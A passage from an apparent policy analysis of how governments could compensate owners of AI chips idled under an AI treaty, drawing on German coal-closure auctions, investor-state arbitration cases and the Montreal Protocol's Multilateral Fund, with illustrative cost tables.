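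The seven auction rounds secured the closure of more than 40 plants with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) says the agency will order the remaining plants to close without compensation, starting with the oldest.

RWE's payment for closing lignite plants works out at about €295,000 per megawatt and LEAG's maximum at about €263,000, roughly four times the average in the first hard-coal auction. Part of the difference is justified, because lignite plants had cheaper fuel and their owners had to pay for mines. But unlike the owners of hard-coal plants, RWE and LEAG did not have to compete for payment.

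### Why later unpaid closure lowers bids

An owner deciding what to bid compares closing now with waiting. Suppose a plant earns €20,000 per megawatt a year and could run for another 15 years. Ignoring interest, the owner would want at least €300,000 per megawatt to close it immediately. If the law will close the plant without payment in five years, the owner loses only €100,000 per megawatt by closing now and would gain from any higher payment.

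The threat lowers the minimum price an owner would accept, but owners who expect every bid to win still ask for more than that minimum. This probably happened in the third round. A falling maximum price limits how much owners can gain by waiting for such a round.

Owners must also believe that the government will carry out the threat. Hard-coal owners had good reason to believe it, since the Constitutional Court had already ruled that closing nuclear plants was not expropriation, and the law gave them years of notice. American chip owners might expect a court to find a taking. If an owner thought it had a one-in-four chance of winning $12,000 per chip in court, its lowest acceptable bid would rise by $3,000 per chip.

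### An auction for idle chips

Suppose a government wants to switch off 100,000 H100-equivalents, divided equally among five owners. It announces that in 12 months it will shut down any still running, without payment. It will first hold two auctions, one now and one in six months, and buy up to 40,000 chips in each. It will pay at most $9,000 per chip in the first auction and $6,000 in the second. Winners must switch off their chips at once and for good.

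**Bids per chip in an illustrative auction**

| Owner | Income before unpaid shutdown | Bid now (maximum $9,000) | Income left after six months | Bid after six months (maximum $6,000) | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | $4,000, wins | – | – | $80 million |
| B | $5,000 | $6,000, wins | – | – | $120 million |
| C | $7,000 | $8,000, loses | $3,500 | $6,000, wins | $120 million |
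| D | $9,500 | no bid | $4,750 | $6,000, wins | $120 million |
| E | $14,000 | no bid | $7,000 | no bid | nothing |

The government pays $440 million for 80,000 chips, or $5,500 each. The three-year-old cluster described earlier was worth about $14,000 per chip, based on its expected income. At that price, all 100,000 chips would cost $1.4 billion.

C and D both ask for the maximum in the second auction because the government has offered to buy as many chips as the two own together. If it offered to buy only 20,000, they would have to compete. D would lose money on any bid below $4,750, so C could win by asking slightly less than that. The government would pay about $95 million in that round instead of $240 million, and D would get nothing when the shutdown came.

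E never bids, because its chips earn more than the government will pay. This is a serious problem for an AI treaty. The most profitable chips are likely to be the newest and most powerful, so an auction would tend to switch off the least dangerous hardware first. The government could restrict E's chips to inference in the meantime, or pay more for newer chips, but either would complicate the auction.

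### Applying the auctions to chips

German coal plants often run for 50 years or more, so the value of most plants changed little over the roughly three years of auctions. Chips lose value much faster. On the earlier assumptions, a three-year-old H100 earns about $8,800 after running costs in the next year and $5,400 in the year after, a drop of nearly 40%. Germany's maximum price fell by 46% over all seven rounds. If the maximum price for chips fell that slowly, many owners would make more money by renting out their chips for another year and selling them to the government once they were obsolete. A freeze on new chips could make waiting even more attractive by keeping rents high.

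The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also leaves almost no time for repeated auctions. It sets a 120-day deadline for consolidation, while Germany announced the results of its first two rounds 121 days apart. A government might manage one quick auction if it had registered the chips and published the rules beforehand.

A 120-day deadline would make the threat of shutdown without compensation very strong. The three-year-old H100 would earn only about $2,900 in that time, so an owner who believed the threat might accept a fifth of what the chip was worth. Many owners would probably sue instead, and those with loans might have to, because such a low payment would not cover their debt. Germany's low prices were easier to accept because owners who refused them could usually keep running their plants for several years.

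Auctions would also work poorly for the largest owners, because there are so few hyperscalers that an auction among them could have as little competition as one between RWE and LEAG. A government might do better to hold an auction for smaller owners and negotiate a formula with the hyperscalers. The auction prices, adjusted for differences in chip age, could then help it judge whether the hyperscalers were asking for too much.

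## Claims by foreign owners before international tribunals

Vattenfall sued Germany over the nuclear exit in the German courts, as RWE did. Because it was a foreign company, it was also able to begin investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor claims damages from a state under an investment treaty. If a consolidation law idled foreign-owned chips, some owners could do the same, though many of the largest foreign owners have no treaty to use. A tribunal might award money that a national court would refuse.

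### How a claim works

To bring a claim, a foreign owner needs a treaty between its own country and the one where it invested. Most treaties define an investment broadly enough to cover machines, buildings, shares, loans and some contract rights. Each side usually picks one arbitrator, and the parties or an arbitration institution choose a third to preside.

Expropriation is the best-known ground for a claim. It is direct if the state seizes the property and indirect if the owner keeps title but loses most of the value or control. *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, by the law firm White & Case, gives the seizure of foreign-owned servers as an example of direct expropriation. A permanent order to switch chips off could be indirect expropriation.

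Investors also often claim a breach of fair and equitable treatment, which forbids arbitrary or disproportionate conduct. This ground does not require a near-total loss. An owner whose chips were only restricted would probably get nothing from an American court, but might win some compensation from a tribunal if officials had broken a specific promise or refused the owner a hearing. A third common ground, national treatment, forbids a state from treating foreign investors worse than comparable local ones.

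A state can reply that it regulated in good faith and without discrimination to protect the public, which many tribunals accept as a defense to indirect expropriation. Some treaties also have a security exception. A government enforcing an AI agreement could add that the agreement required it to act, but this would be a weak defense against an investor whose home country had not joined.

An investor who wins an expropriation claim is usually awarded the investment's fair market value just before the government's action became known. For other breaches, tribunals try to put the investor in the position it would have been in without the breach. They often value an established business by its expected future income, which can include income from contracts. A foreign AI company that rented chips might therefore have a claim where an American one would get nothing under *Omnia*.

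Collecting an award can be the hardest part of a claim. Members of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center, must treat its awards like final judgments of their own courts. For most other awards, the investor relies on the 1958 New York Convention, which lets courts refuse enforcement on limited grounds. If a state won't pay, its embassies and military property are usually immune from seizure, so the investor must find commercial assets. The investor may also be unable to sell the award for quick cash. According to HFW's *International Arbitration Quarterly* (2026), an English court has ruled that the holder of an ICSID award may not assign it.

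### India's canceled satellite lease

In 2005, the Indian company Devas agreed to lease radio spectrum on two satellites from Antrix, a company the Indian government owned. Devas was renting capacity on someone else's hardware, much as AI companies rent chips. Deutsche Telekom, through a Singapore subsidiary, later paid about $97 million for just under 20% of Devas. In February 2011, a cabinet committee annulled the lease, and India later defended the decision on security grounds.

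Three arbitrations followed. Devas claimed against Antrix under the lease, while Devas's Mauritian shareholders and Deutsche Telekom each claimed against India under separate treaties. Both treaties had a security exception, but the two treaty tribunals disagreed about whether it protected India.

IISD's *India found in breach of BIT with Germany by UNCITRAL tribunal* explains the December 2017 ruling in Deutsche Telekom's case. The German treaty allowed restrictions "to the extent necessary for" protecting essential security interests. The tribunal accepted that military needs would qualify, but it rejected India's defense entirely. Indian officials had almost always listed military needs together with "societal needs" such as train tracking and rural communication, and there was no sign that the cabinet committee had allocated the spectrum to the military.

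The tribunal also found that India had breached its duty of fair and equitable treatment. Officials had rushed to cancel the lease after press reports of corruption, without ever giving Devas or Deutsche Telekom a chance to answer their concerns. The tribunal did not decide the expropriation claim because doing so would not have changed the damages.

In the Mauritian shareholders' case, the exception covered measures "directed to the protection of" essential security interests, a looser test than necessity, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2016). White & Case report that the tribunal attributed 60% of the cancellation to security and reduced the damages accordingly. The wording probably explains only part of the difference between the two rulings. Faced with mixed motives, this tribunal divided the loss, while the other held that India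 had not proved its defense.

For chips, the choice between these approaches could matter more than the valuation method. The owner of the $430 million cluster in the earlier example would be due the full amount if the tribunal rejected the security defense, but only $172 million if it found that security accounted for 60% of the government's decision to take the cluster.

A government that expected such claims would need to record its security reasons separately from any other aims. One reader of *AI 2040* suggested reassigning the chips to work such as scientific simulation, but a tribunal that followed the Deutsche Telekom ruling might treat that as evidence that security was not the real reason for taking them. The draft treaty's 120-day deadline would leave little time to hear owners' objections.

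Devas won the largest award, $562.5 million, in 2015. In 2020, the treaty tribunals awarded about $111 million to the Mauritian shareholders and $93 million to Deutsche Telekom, all before interest. Deutsche Telekom's award was roughly what it had invested. A separate opinion in the Permanent Court of Arbitration case argued that a business that has never had revenue should not be valued on projected income. That objection would apply to an unfinished data center but not to a running cluster with signed customers.

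None of the winners collected easily. Antrix began proceedings to wind up Devas in 2021, while the investors pursued Indian assets abroad, according to *The Indian Satellite Saga and Retaliation*. Singapore's highest court allowed Deutsche Telekom to enforce its award in 2023. But more than 14 years after the cancellation, an American appeals court told a lower court to reconsider India's defenses, including whether the dispute belonged in arbitration (Simson 2025, *DC Circ. Nixes Enforcement Of $156M India Award*).

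### Huawei's claim against Sweden

In October 2020, Sweden's telecom regulator barred operators from using Huawei equipment in new 5G networks. Huawei says operators also had to remove its equipment from existing 3G and 4G networks by 2025. The company began an ICSID case in January 2022 under a 1982 treaty between China and Sweden. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency, lists the claim at 5.2 billion Swedish kronor, or about $569 million. Huawei alleges indirect expropriation and breaches of the standards of national treatment and fair and equitable treatment.

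The tribunal held its hearing in London from November 25 to December 5, 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set deadlines of May 2025 for the last main briefs and June 2025 for submissions on costs. No award appears to have been published by early December 2026.

Huawei supplied the equipment but did not own the networks. If it won its claim against Sweden, chip makers might try to claim for sales lost to a consolidation law. They would find it harder to argue a breach of national treatment, because Sweden named Huawei, while the draft treaty would cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A neutral law can still discriminate in practice, for example if officials approved mostly local companies' sites as monitored facilities.

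*Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that a national court in Copenhagen found that the removal of Huawei equipment from TDC NET's network went beyond regulation and entitled the company to damages. The sum is small, but the ruling suggests that international tribunals may not always be the better forum.

A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia could be more relevant to owners who keep title but lose control. The Dutch government intervened in the company in September 2025. An interim chief executive now runs it, and a trust holds most of the shares. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has served notice of a treaty claim, according to White & Case. If an international body could switch off an owner's chips, that owner might bring a similar claim.

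### Vattenfall and the Dutch coal plants

Vattenfall brought its nuclear claim in 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. UNCTAD lists the claim at €4.7 billion. The tribunal closed the case in November 2021 without ruling on liability, after Vattenfall received about 30% of that sum in the settlement described in the previous section. RWE could not use the treaty against its own government, yet it received the same price per megawatt-hour. Arbitration therefore does not seem to have gotten Vattenfall a better rate, though the threat of a large award may have made Germany more willing to settle with both companies.

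RWE did use the treaty against the Netherlands. A 2019 Dutch law required coal plants to stop burning coal by 2030, as Mining Weekly's *Energy giants lose bid to win compensation for forced coal plant closures* reports. RWE and another German company, Uniper, had opened plants there in 2015 and 2016 and expected to run them for about 40 years. RWE claimed €1.4 billion and Uniper €1 billion. Both started ICSID cases in early 2021 and also sued in Dutch courts.

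The Dutch court refused compensation. According to DutchNews.nl (2022), it held that the law was proportionate and that the owners should have foreseen a change. Both companies appealed.

The arbitrations ended before any tribunal decided whether compensation was due. The Netherlands asked the German courts to declare RWE's case inadmissible, because EU law does not let companies from one member state use this kind of arbitration against another. Germany's highest civil court agreed in 2023. IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued* (2024) reports that RWE then dropped its case with Dutch consent. Uniper had already withdrawn at the German government's request, according to SOMO's *Energy giant RWE withdraws billion-euro claim against the Netherlands*.

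Investors from outside the EU can still arbitrate. In a Polish case, an award was invalid for four investors from EU countries but remained valid for a fifth from Switzerland, according to the Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award*. If Germany idled two neighboring clusters, each owner's nationality could similarly determine whether it had a claim. The Energy Charter Treaty would cover only energy assets, such as a power plant built for a data center.

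The Dutch ruling would help a government less if it gave chip owners 120 days' notice instead of a decade. The argument that owners could have foreseen a ban would also depend on when they bought their chips. A treaty drafted by a nonprofit is weak evidence that a ban was coming, but an announcement of official negotiations would be much stronger.

### Which chip owners have a treaty

American companies are building some of their largest foreign sites in the United Arab Emirates and India, where they have no treaty rights because the United States has no investment treaty with either country. Microsoft said in 2025 that it would spend $15.2 billion in the Emirates by 2029, and Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in India. The table shows the main treaty routes but leaves out claims that an owner might bring through a subsidiary in a third country.

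**Treaty routes to arbitration for foreign owners**

| Location of the hardware | Owner's home country | Treaty allowing arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait | United States | None |
| Bahrain, Oman | United States | Investment treaty with Bahrain, trade agreement with Oman |
| India | United States | None |
| Singapore, Vietnam | United States | Trade agreements |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Philippines | United States | None |
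| Saudi Arabia | China | 1996 investment treaty |
| Southeast Asia | China | 2009 agreement with the regional bloc ASEAN |
| United States | Singapore, South Korea | Trade agreements |
| United States | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Canada, Japan, Britain, Germany, China | None |

Chinese companies are thus better covered than American ones in much of Southeast Asia. UNCTAD lists claims by Chinese investors against Vietnam and Cambodia under the 2009 agreement, and a Hong Kong telecom group's claim against Saudi Arabia under the 1996 treaty. But older Chinese treaties often allow arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. AsiaPhos, a Singaporean mining company, claimed $170 million from China under such a treaty, and in 2023 the tribunal ruled that it lacked jurisdiction.

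India has ended most of its older investment treaties since 2016, including the two that the Devas investors used. Investments made before a treaty ended remain protected for some years, but chips bought since then are not covered.

The United States, where most of the world's AI chips are, faces few possible treaty claims. Gulf state funds and Canadian pension managers would have to rely on American courts. South Korean and Singaporean investors could arbitrate, but their countries' trade agreements with the United States let the US government decide for itself what its security requires. Under the South Korean agreement, a tribunal must accept the security exception once a government invokes it.

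Owners without a treaty may still be able to reach a tribunal by negotiating an arbitration clause with a state-owned partner, as Devas did in the lease under which it was awarded $562.5 million. They may also be able to invest through a subsidiary in a country that has a suitable treaty. The Emirates, for example, have a treaty with Sweden and, according to UNCTAD, settled a claim under it in 2022.

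An owner that wants to claim under another country's treaty has to set up a subsidiary there early. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary in 2011, after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes. It then brought a claim under Hong Kong's treaty with Australia, and the tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse. Chip owners who reorganized after treaty talks began would risk the same result. Political risk insurance might protect some of them, but not against good-faith regulation.

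### What drafters could do

The governments writing an AI agreement could state that consolidation protects their essential security, and that this overrides their existing investment treaties with one another. If each government could judge for itself what was necessary, few claims would succeed. But a government could then seize foreign chips, give them to a local company and claim that security required it. Foreign lenders would probably charge more to finance chips in any country where they expected this. A narrower exception could apply only if the international technical body confirmed that the agreement called for the measure, so owners could still bring claims over opportunistic seizures.

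A carve-out would instead remove one subject from arbitration. Philip Morris's lawsuits led the negotiators of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, to let governments block arbitration over tobacco controls. The United States withdrew before the agreement took effect, but the remaining members kept the clause in its successor. A similar clause for chips would be clear and would stop investors from threatening huge claims to weaken the rules. But it would leave owners in countries with poor courts without an independent hearing.

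A carve-out in one treaty may also fail if another treaty lacks it. Many treaties contain a most-favored-nation clause, which entitles investors to treatment as good as the state gives investors from any other country. The Swedish Supreme Court's *An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent* (2026) reports the court's June 2026 ruling that one such clause let an investor borrow a more favorable arbitration provision from a different treaty. Vinge's *Swedish Supreme Court* notes that tribunals had long disagreed on the point. Drafters would need to exclude such borrowing explicitly. They could change many treaties through a single agreement, like the one 23 EU countries signed in 2020 to end their investment treaties with one another.

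Governments could also settle all claims between them for a lump sum. In 1979, China agreed to pay $80.5 million for American property it had taken after the revolution. An American commission had valued the claims at about $197 million, so owners received about 41 cents on the dollar, some 30 years late. A settlement agreed before consolidation began could pay much sooner, and each government would know the most it would have to pay. But owners would have little say in the amount, and a fixed sum could be far too small if a temporary restriction became a long shutdown.

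The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal is a more encouraging precedent for owners. The two countries created it in 1981 as part of the agreement that ended the crisis over American hostages in Tehran. It has nine members, three from each country and three from elsewhere. It received nearly 4,000 claims, about 2,800 of them for less than $250,000 each, and the governments settled most of these smaller claims together in 1990 for $105 million. Americans have received over $2.5 billion in all.

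American claimants could collect from Iran because it had put $1 billion of its frozen assets into a security account, which it had to top up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Winners did not have to pursue Iranian property in other countries, as the Devas investors have pursued India's. Large cases still took many years. A chip tribunal would need a similar account, but there would be no frozen assets to fill it, and Amazon's New Carlisle data center alone cost 14 times what the American claimants received.

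A tribunal of this kind would suit foreign owners best if it applied a published price formula and paid part of each claim at the start, leaving only disputed amounts for the arbitrators. Governments might accept it more readily if owners had to give up all other claims. The US government could probably impose that condition on American companies with claims abroad. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the order that moved American claims against Iran out of US courts, though it left open whether the companies could seek compensation from the US government for a taking.

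## The Montreal Protocol's fund for sharing costs between countries

Arbitration settles what one government owes one foreign owner, often years after the loss. Governments can also agree in advance to share a treaty's costs, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals. Richer members pay into a Multilateral Fund, which helps factories in developing countries convert or close. An AI treaty could copy many of the Fund's rules, but copying its rule on who pays could leave taxpayers in other countries compensating American technology companies.

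### Who pays and who decides

China and India stayed out of the treaty until its members agreed in 1990 to create the Fund. Only developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year before 1999 can receive money. In 2012, 148 countries qualified, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2013). The other members contribute according to the UN's budget scale, which depends mainly on national income.

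The Fund's executive committee has seven donor and seven recipient countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (1999). If they cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the donors and most of the recipients, so neither group can set the terms alone.

This balance matters because recipients help negotiate their own payments. In 1999, China joined Brazil, Canada, India, Italy and the United States in proposing the terms for closing its own CFC plants, according to the Multilateral Fund.

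### Incremental costs and two exclusions

The Fund pays only incremental costs, meaning the extra costs of complying with the treaty minus any savings. The agreed list of these costs includes new equipment, patents and retraining. It also includes the early closure or forced idleness of a plant, which would be a suitable category for switched-off chips.

The committee limits how much it will pay per kilogram of chemical eliminated. For factories making household refrigerators, the limit during the CFC phase-out was $13.76. Suppose such a factory used 50 tons of CFCs a year, and converting it cost $700,000 but saved $100,000 in running costs. The incremental cost would be $600,000, or $12 per kilogram, and the Fund could pay all of it. If the incremental cost were $900,000, the Fund would pay at most $688,000.

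Two rules exclude some costs. The Fund does not pay to convert CFC equipment installed after July 25, 1995, so owners could not expand after that date and have the Fund pay to convert the new equipment. It also reduces its payment in proportion to the share of the firm owned by multinationals from richer countries. If an American company owned 40% of the refrigerator factory, the Fund would pay $360,000 of the $600,000.

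The ownership rule would make a large difference for chips, because American companies own much of the AI hardware in the Gulf, India and Southeast Asia, and a fund with this rule would pay them nothing for it. The host governments would have no reason to object, since the money would not have gone to local firms anyway.

### Closing China's chemical plants

In 1999, the committee agreed to pay China $150 million to close all its CFC plants over ten years. China was then the world's largest CFC producer, according to edie. The project also trained local environmental officials. The committee approved a similar agreement with India later that year.

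The treaty froze developing countries' CFC production in 1999 and required them to cut it by 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 and 100% by 2010. China agreed to keep its national output below a limit that fell over time. The World Bank managed the project for the Fund and arranged audits, in which inspectors compared each plant's reported output with the raw materials it had used. The committee released money in installments as China met its targets.

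In July 2007, China closed five of its last six plants, about two and a half years ahead of the deadline. A World Bank vice president called this "a significant milestone" in a statement carried by Global Policy Forum, and the World Bank (2014) wrote that the closures had directly helped the world comply with the treaty. The Bank had managed the project it was praising, but the early closures support its view.

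The committee used the same method for HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs. It offered China up to $385 million to end production by 2030, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. China had to dismantle production lines that made HCFCs only for controlled uses. It also had to ensure that plants receiving money did not start making HCFCs as a raw material for other products, a use the treaty still allows.

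China received the first $95 million in April 2013 in exchange for verified annual cuts, according to the World Bank's *China Receives US$95 Million Grant to End Production of Ozone-Depleting Global-Warming Gases* (2013). It had yet to receive about three-quarters of the money, which gave it a strong reason to continue. By September 2014, China had closed five production lines. The World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014) reports that the closures ended 58,864 tons of production and removed 88,000 tons of capacity. About a third of that capacity had apparently been idle.

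The agreement covered unused capacity, because an owner could otherwise restart it. The drafters of a chip treaty would face the same choice about chips in storage. Someone could install these chips later, but they earn nothing while stored, so compensation for lost income would give their owners no reason to report them.

China also had a strong bargaining position. It accounted for 92% of the developing world's HCFC production during the payment talks, according to EIA's *China Agrees to Massive Climate Mitigation*. The donors could not meet their goal by paying other countries instead, just as Germany could not close most of its lignite plants without RWE and LEAG.

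Auditing known plants did not prevent secret production. From 2013, monitoring stations detected rising levels of CFC-11, a banned chemical, and investigators later traced more than half of the increase to China. The government then cracked down on illegal producers. This problem could be worse under an AI treaty, because CFCs eventually show up in the atmosphere, while 50 hidden chips would leave no comparable trace.

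### The Fund's budget and results

Donors have paid roughly $5 billion into the fund since 1991. Most projects are small. At one meeting in 2026, the Executive Committee approved $111.3 million for 93 countries and two wider programs, or about $1.2 million each, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

Members set a new budget every three years, after an expert panel estimates how much the Fund needs. Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024) reports a record budget of $965 million for 2024–2026. In November 2026, members agreed on only $695 million for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier budgets.

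The expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the new budget covers about 41–57% of it. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short of real needs. The large unspent balance suggests some projects were moving slowly, but it doesn't show that countries need less money.

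Donors can also be late. The pandemic delayed members' agreement on the 2021–2023 budget until July 2022, halfway through the period, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol concludes Multilateral Fund replenishment talks*.

The treaty has been very successful. By the Ozone Secretariat's count, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The consulting firm ICF evaluated the Fund for its members in 2012 and found it broadly effective. The Fund's contribution to the treaty's success is harder to determine, because the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and chemical companies developed substitutes. The Fund probably mattered most in persuading China and India to join, since without them other countries' cuts could have achieved much less.

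### How chips differ from chemicals

Substitutes kept the Fund's costs low. A refrigerator factory could switch to another chemical and keep selling refrigerators, so the Fund paid only for the switch. A chip owner, however, could not replace a banned training run with a permitted one of equal value. Incremental cost would still be a useful standard for compensating chip owners, because the government would subtract whatever they gained from scarcity. If an owner lost $100 million of training income, spent $10 million on monitoring equipment and earned $40 million more from inference because chips were scarce, its incremental cost would be $70 million.

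Payment by installment would suit governments better than owners. The treaty set national limits, so the Fund could withhold China's next installment if the country missed its target. A fund for chips could likewise pay a government in stages as inspectors confirmed that its clusters were in monitored facilities. But owners with loans could not wait for those inspections, so the government would have to pay them quickly and let the fund reimburse it later.

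The largest difference is who owns the assets. The Fund paid poorer countries to give up factories, whereas most AI chips belong to companies in the United States, which is richer than nearly every country that might contribute.

### Who would pay whom

Suppose governments created a $100 billion fund that paid chip owners in proportion to their chips. This is less than the earlier estimate of $135 billion for restricting the world's chips in place. The table compares contributions based on national income with contributions based on chips owned.

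The income shares are approximate shares of world output. American companies' 80% share of the world's chips is an assumption, based on the 71% that five hyperscalers alone owned at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned about 5%. The split of the remaining 15% is a guess.

**Illustrative contributions to a $100 billion fund**

| | Owners receive | Government pays, by income | Net gain or loss, by income | Government pays, by chips owned | Net gain or loss, by chips owned |
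|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $80 billion | $26 billion | $54 billion gain | $80 billion | none |
| China | $5 billion | $17 billion | $12 billion loss | $5 billion | none |
| Other rich countries | $10 billion | $33 billion | $23 billion loss | $10 billion | none |
| Other developing countries | $5 billion | $24 billion | $19 billion loss | $5 billion | none |

Under the income rule, the rest of the world would send American companies $54 billion, including $19 billion from developing countries other than China. The UN's actual scale gives poorer countries a discount, which would reduce their share and raise the shares of China and rich countries.

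Copying the Montreal rule exactly would exempt all developing countries, including China, from paying. The United States would then pay $44 billion. Europe, Japan and other rich countries would pay $56 billion and lose $46 billion overall, of which $36 billion would go to American owners.

One argument for sharing the cost this way is that every country would benefit if the treaty prevented a disaster that threatened everyone, and countries with more income could afford to pay more. But foreign taxpayers would reasonably ask why they should protect investors in very profitable companies, especially when those companies had bought the chips to build the technology that caused the danger.

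Under the ownership rule, each government would in effect compensate its own companies, and no money would cross a border. A common fund would then be useful mainly for making every country apply the same price formula. Without a shared formula, a government could overpay its companies as a hidden subsidy, or underpay them and face lawsuits from foreign investors.

### What the draft treaty implies

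Under the draft treaty, the United States and China, as the first members of the executive council, would decide how to split the coalition's regular budget between them. They could use the same arrangement to fund compensation.

If the two governments divided the $100 billion in proportion to national income, the United States would pay about $60 billion and China about $40 billion. China would pay $35 billion more than its own companies received. About $20 billion of that would go to American owners and $15 billion to owners in other countries. If they divided the cost in proportion to chips owned instead, the United States would pay about $94 billion, or $14 billion more than American companies received.

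It is hard to imagine China's government paying Amazon and Google to obey a treaty, or Congress paying most of the compensation owed to foreign owners. Most likely, each government would compensate its own companies under its own law. American owners would then depend on the Takings Clause and any further compensation Congress chose to provide.

A council of only the United States and China would also be a poor judge of everyone's claims, because the two countries would set the terms for companies elsewhere while having a direct interest in payments to their own. A committee modeled on the Fund's could give half its seats to countries with few chips. Those countries would need that protection if the council asked them to contribute, but the governments of the main chip owners might refuse to let countries with little at stake decide how much American companies received.

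A smaller fund would fit the Montreal model much better. It could compensate local owners in developing countries, such as universities and small cloud companies, but not multinationals. In the table, owners in developing countries other than China would receive $5 billion, about as much as the Multilateral Fund has collected in its history. Rich countries could plausibly raise that much, though they would have to raise it in months instead of decades.

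### Permitted computing as payment in kind

Many countries own so few chips that compensation would mean little to them, but joining a treaty would still mean accepting inspections and giving up any plans for their own AI industry. Scher and colleagues suggest offering these countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions if stronger pressure is needed. Members could also limit chip sales to non-members and stop them from renting chips remotely or using AI models.

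Access to computing would be a payment in kind rather than in money, which the Montreal Protocol also accepts for some contributions. If members set aside 200,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of the stock at the end of 2025, for countries with few chips, this capacity would be worth about $2.8 billion a year, or 12 times the Multilateral Fund's average yearly budget for 2027–2029. This estimate uses the earlier rent of $2 an hour and assumes the chips are in use 80% of the time.

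This capacity could cost much less to provide. A ban on large training runs would leave some chips without their most profitable use, and the owner of a chip with no other customer would pay only for the electricity, space and staff needed to run it. At the earlier figure of 60 cents an hour, running 200,000 chips would cost about $1.1 billion a year. If paying customers wanted the chips, however, members would have to compensate the owners for lost rent. Free capacity could also reduce rents across the market, which would hurt the owners the treaty was trying to compensate.

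For small owners who had to move their chips, computing time could replace most of what they lost. A university that gave up 24 H100s with three years of useful life left could receive about 630,000 hours of H100 time at a monitored facility. Nobody would need to estimate the chips' market value, and the university would no longer pay to run them. A company whose business was renting out chips would be harder to compensate, because it would also need permission to resell the hours.

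Countries might value the offered computing time at less than its market price. A country without skilled engineers or reliable internet could not use much of it, and a poor government might prefer cash for hospitals. Members could let each country choose how much of its benefit to take as computing time, but some would probably take as much cash as possible.

Access is also easier to withdraw than money already paid. If the United States or China hosted most of the chips, either could threaten to cut off a smaller country during an unrelated dispute. That country would be safer with a monitored facility on its own territory. But the draft treaty forbids members from spreading chips across more sites than inspectors can cover, so only some countries could have one. The others might ask for computing time at facilities in several countries, so that no single host could cut them off completely.

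## How the prospect of payment changes buying before a ban

A promise of compensation, in money or in computing time, would affect chip owners before any ban began. A company that expected the government to buy its chips would have less to lose from a ban, so it might buy more chips beforehand. If it expected no compensation, it might buy fewer or plan to hide the ones it had. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem since the 1980s as part of the theory of legal transitions, which concerns changes in law that raise or lower the value of existing investments.

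### The investment rule

In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) found that if the chance of a government taking land does not depend on how owners use it, paying them nothing is efficient. Paying them in full is inefficient because it creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

The same reasoning can be applied to chips. Let *k* be the cost of a chip, *v* its value to the buyer if there is no ban, *p* the chance of a ban, and *c* the payment if a ban comes. The buyer gains from the purchase if

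(1 − p)v + pc > k

If a chip costs k and a ban with probability p would reduce its value from v to zero, buying it benefits society only if (1 − p)v > k. Compensation doesn't affect this condition because it only moves money from taxpayers to the owner.

Suppose a company can buy a chip for $30,000. The chip will be worth $36,000 to the company if there is no ban and nothing if there is, and the chance of a ban is 25%. Without compensation, the chip is worth $27,000 on average, so the company does not buy it. Compensation at half the purchase price raises that average to $30,750, and full compensation raises it to $34,500. In both cases the company buys the chip, even though it is a bad investment for society.

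A company also has to decide how many chips to buy. The table uses the same price and 25% risk. It assumes that the first chip would be worth $60,000 to the company and that each further chip would be worth steadily less, down to $30,000 for the 10,000th.

**One company's purchases under three levels of compensation**

| Payment per banned chip | Chips bought | Company spends | Government pays if a ban comes | Expected gain to society |
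|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,667 | $200 million | nothing | $50 million |
| Half the price | 8,333 | $250 million | $125 million | $47 million |
| Full price | 10,000 | $300 million | $300 million | $37.5 million |

If the company expects full payment, it buys as many chips as it would if a ban were impossible. Half payment causes only a quarter of the loss to society that full payment does, because the extra chips the company buys are nearly worth buying. Partial compensation may therefore be a reasonable compromise where owners need some protection.

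The effect would be smaller if the law only restricted how chips were used where they already were. In the earlier calculation, this cost owners about an eighth of their hardware's value. Full payment for that loss on a $36,000 chip would be $4,500, so a 25% chance of receiving it is worth $1,125, or about 3% of the purchase price.

Even a small chance of a buyout could be worth a lot to the industry. If chips make up 30–65% of the roughly $730 billion that the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, a 5% chance of full compensation for those chips would be worth $11–24 billion to them. But AI companies already want more chips than they can get, so the extra demand created by the prospect of compensation might at first raise chip prices more than chip production.

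### Why Kaplow would leave losses with owners

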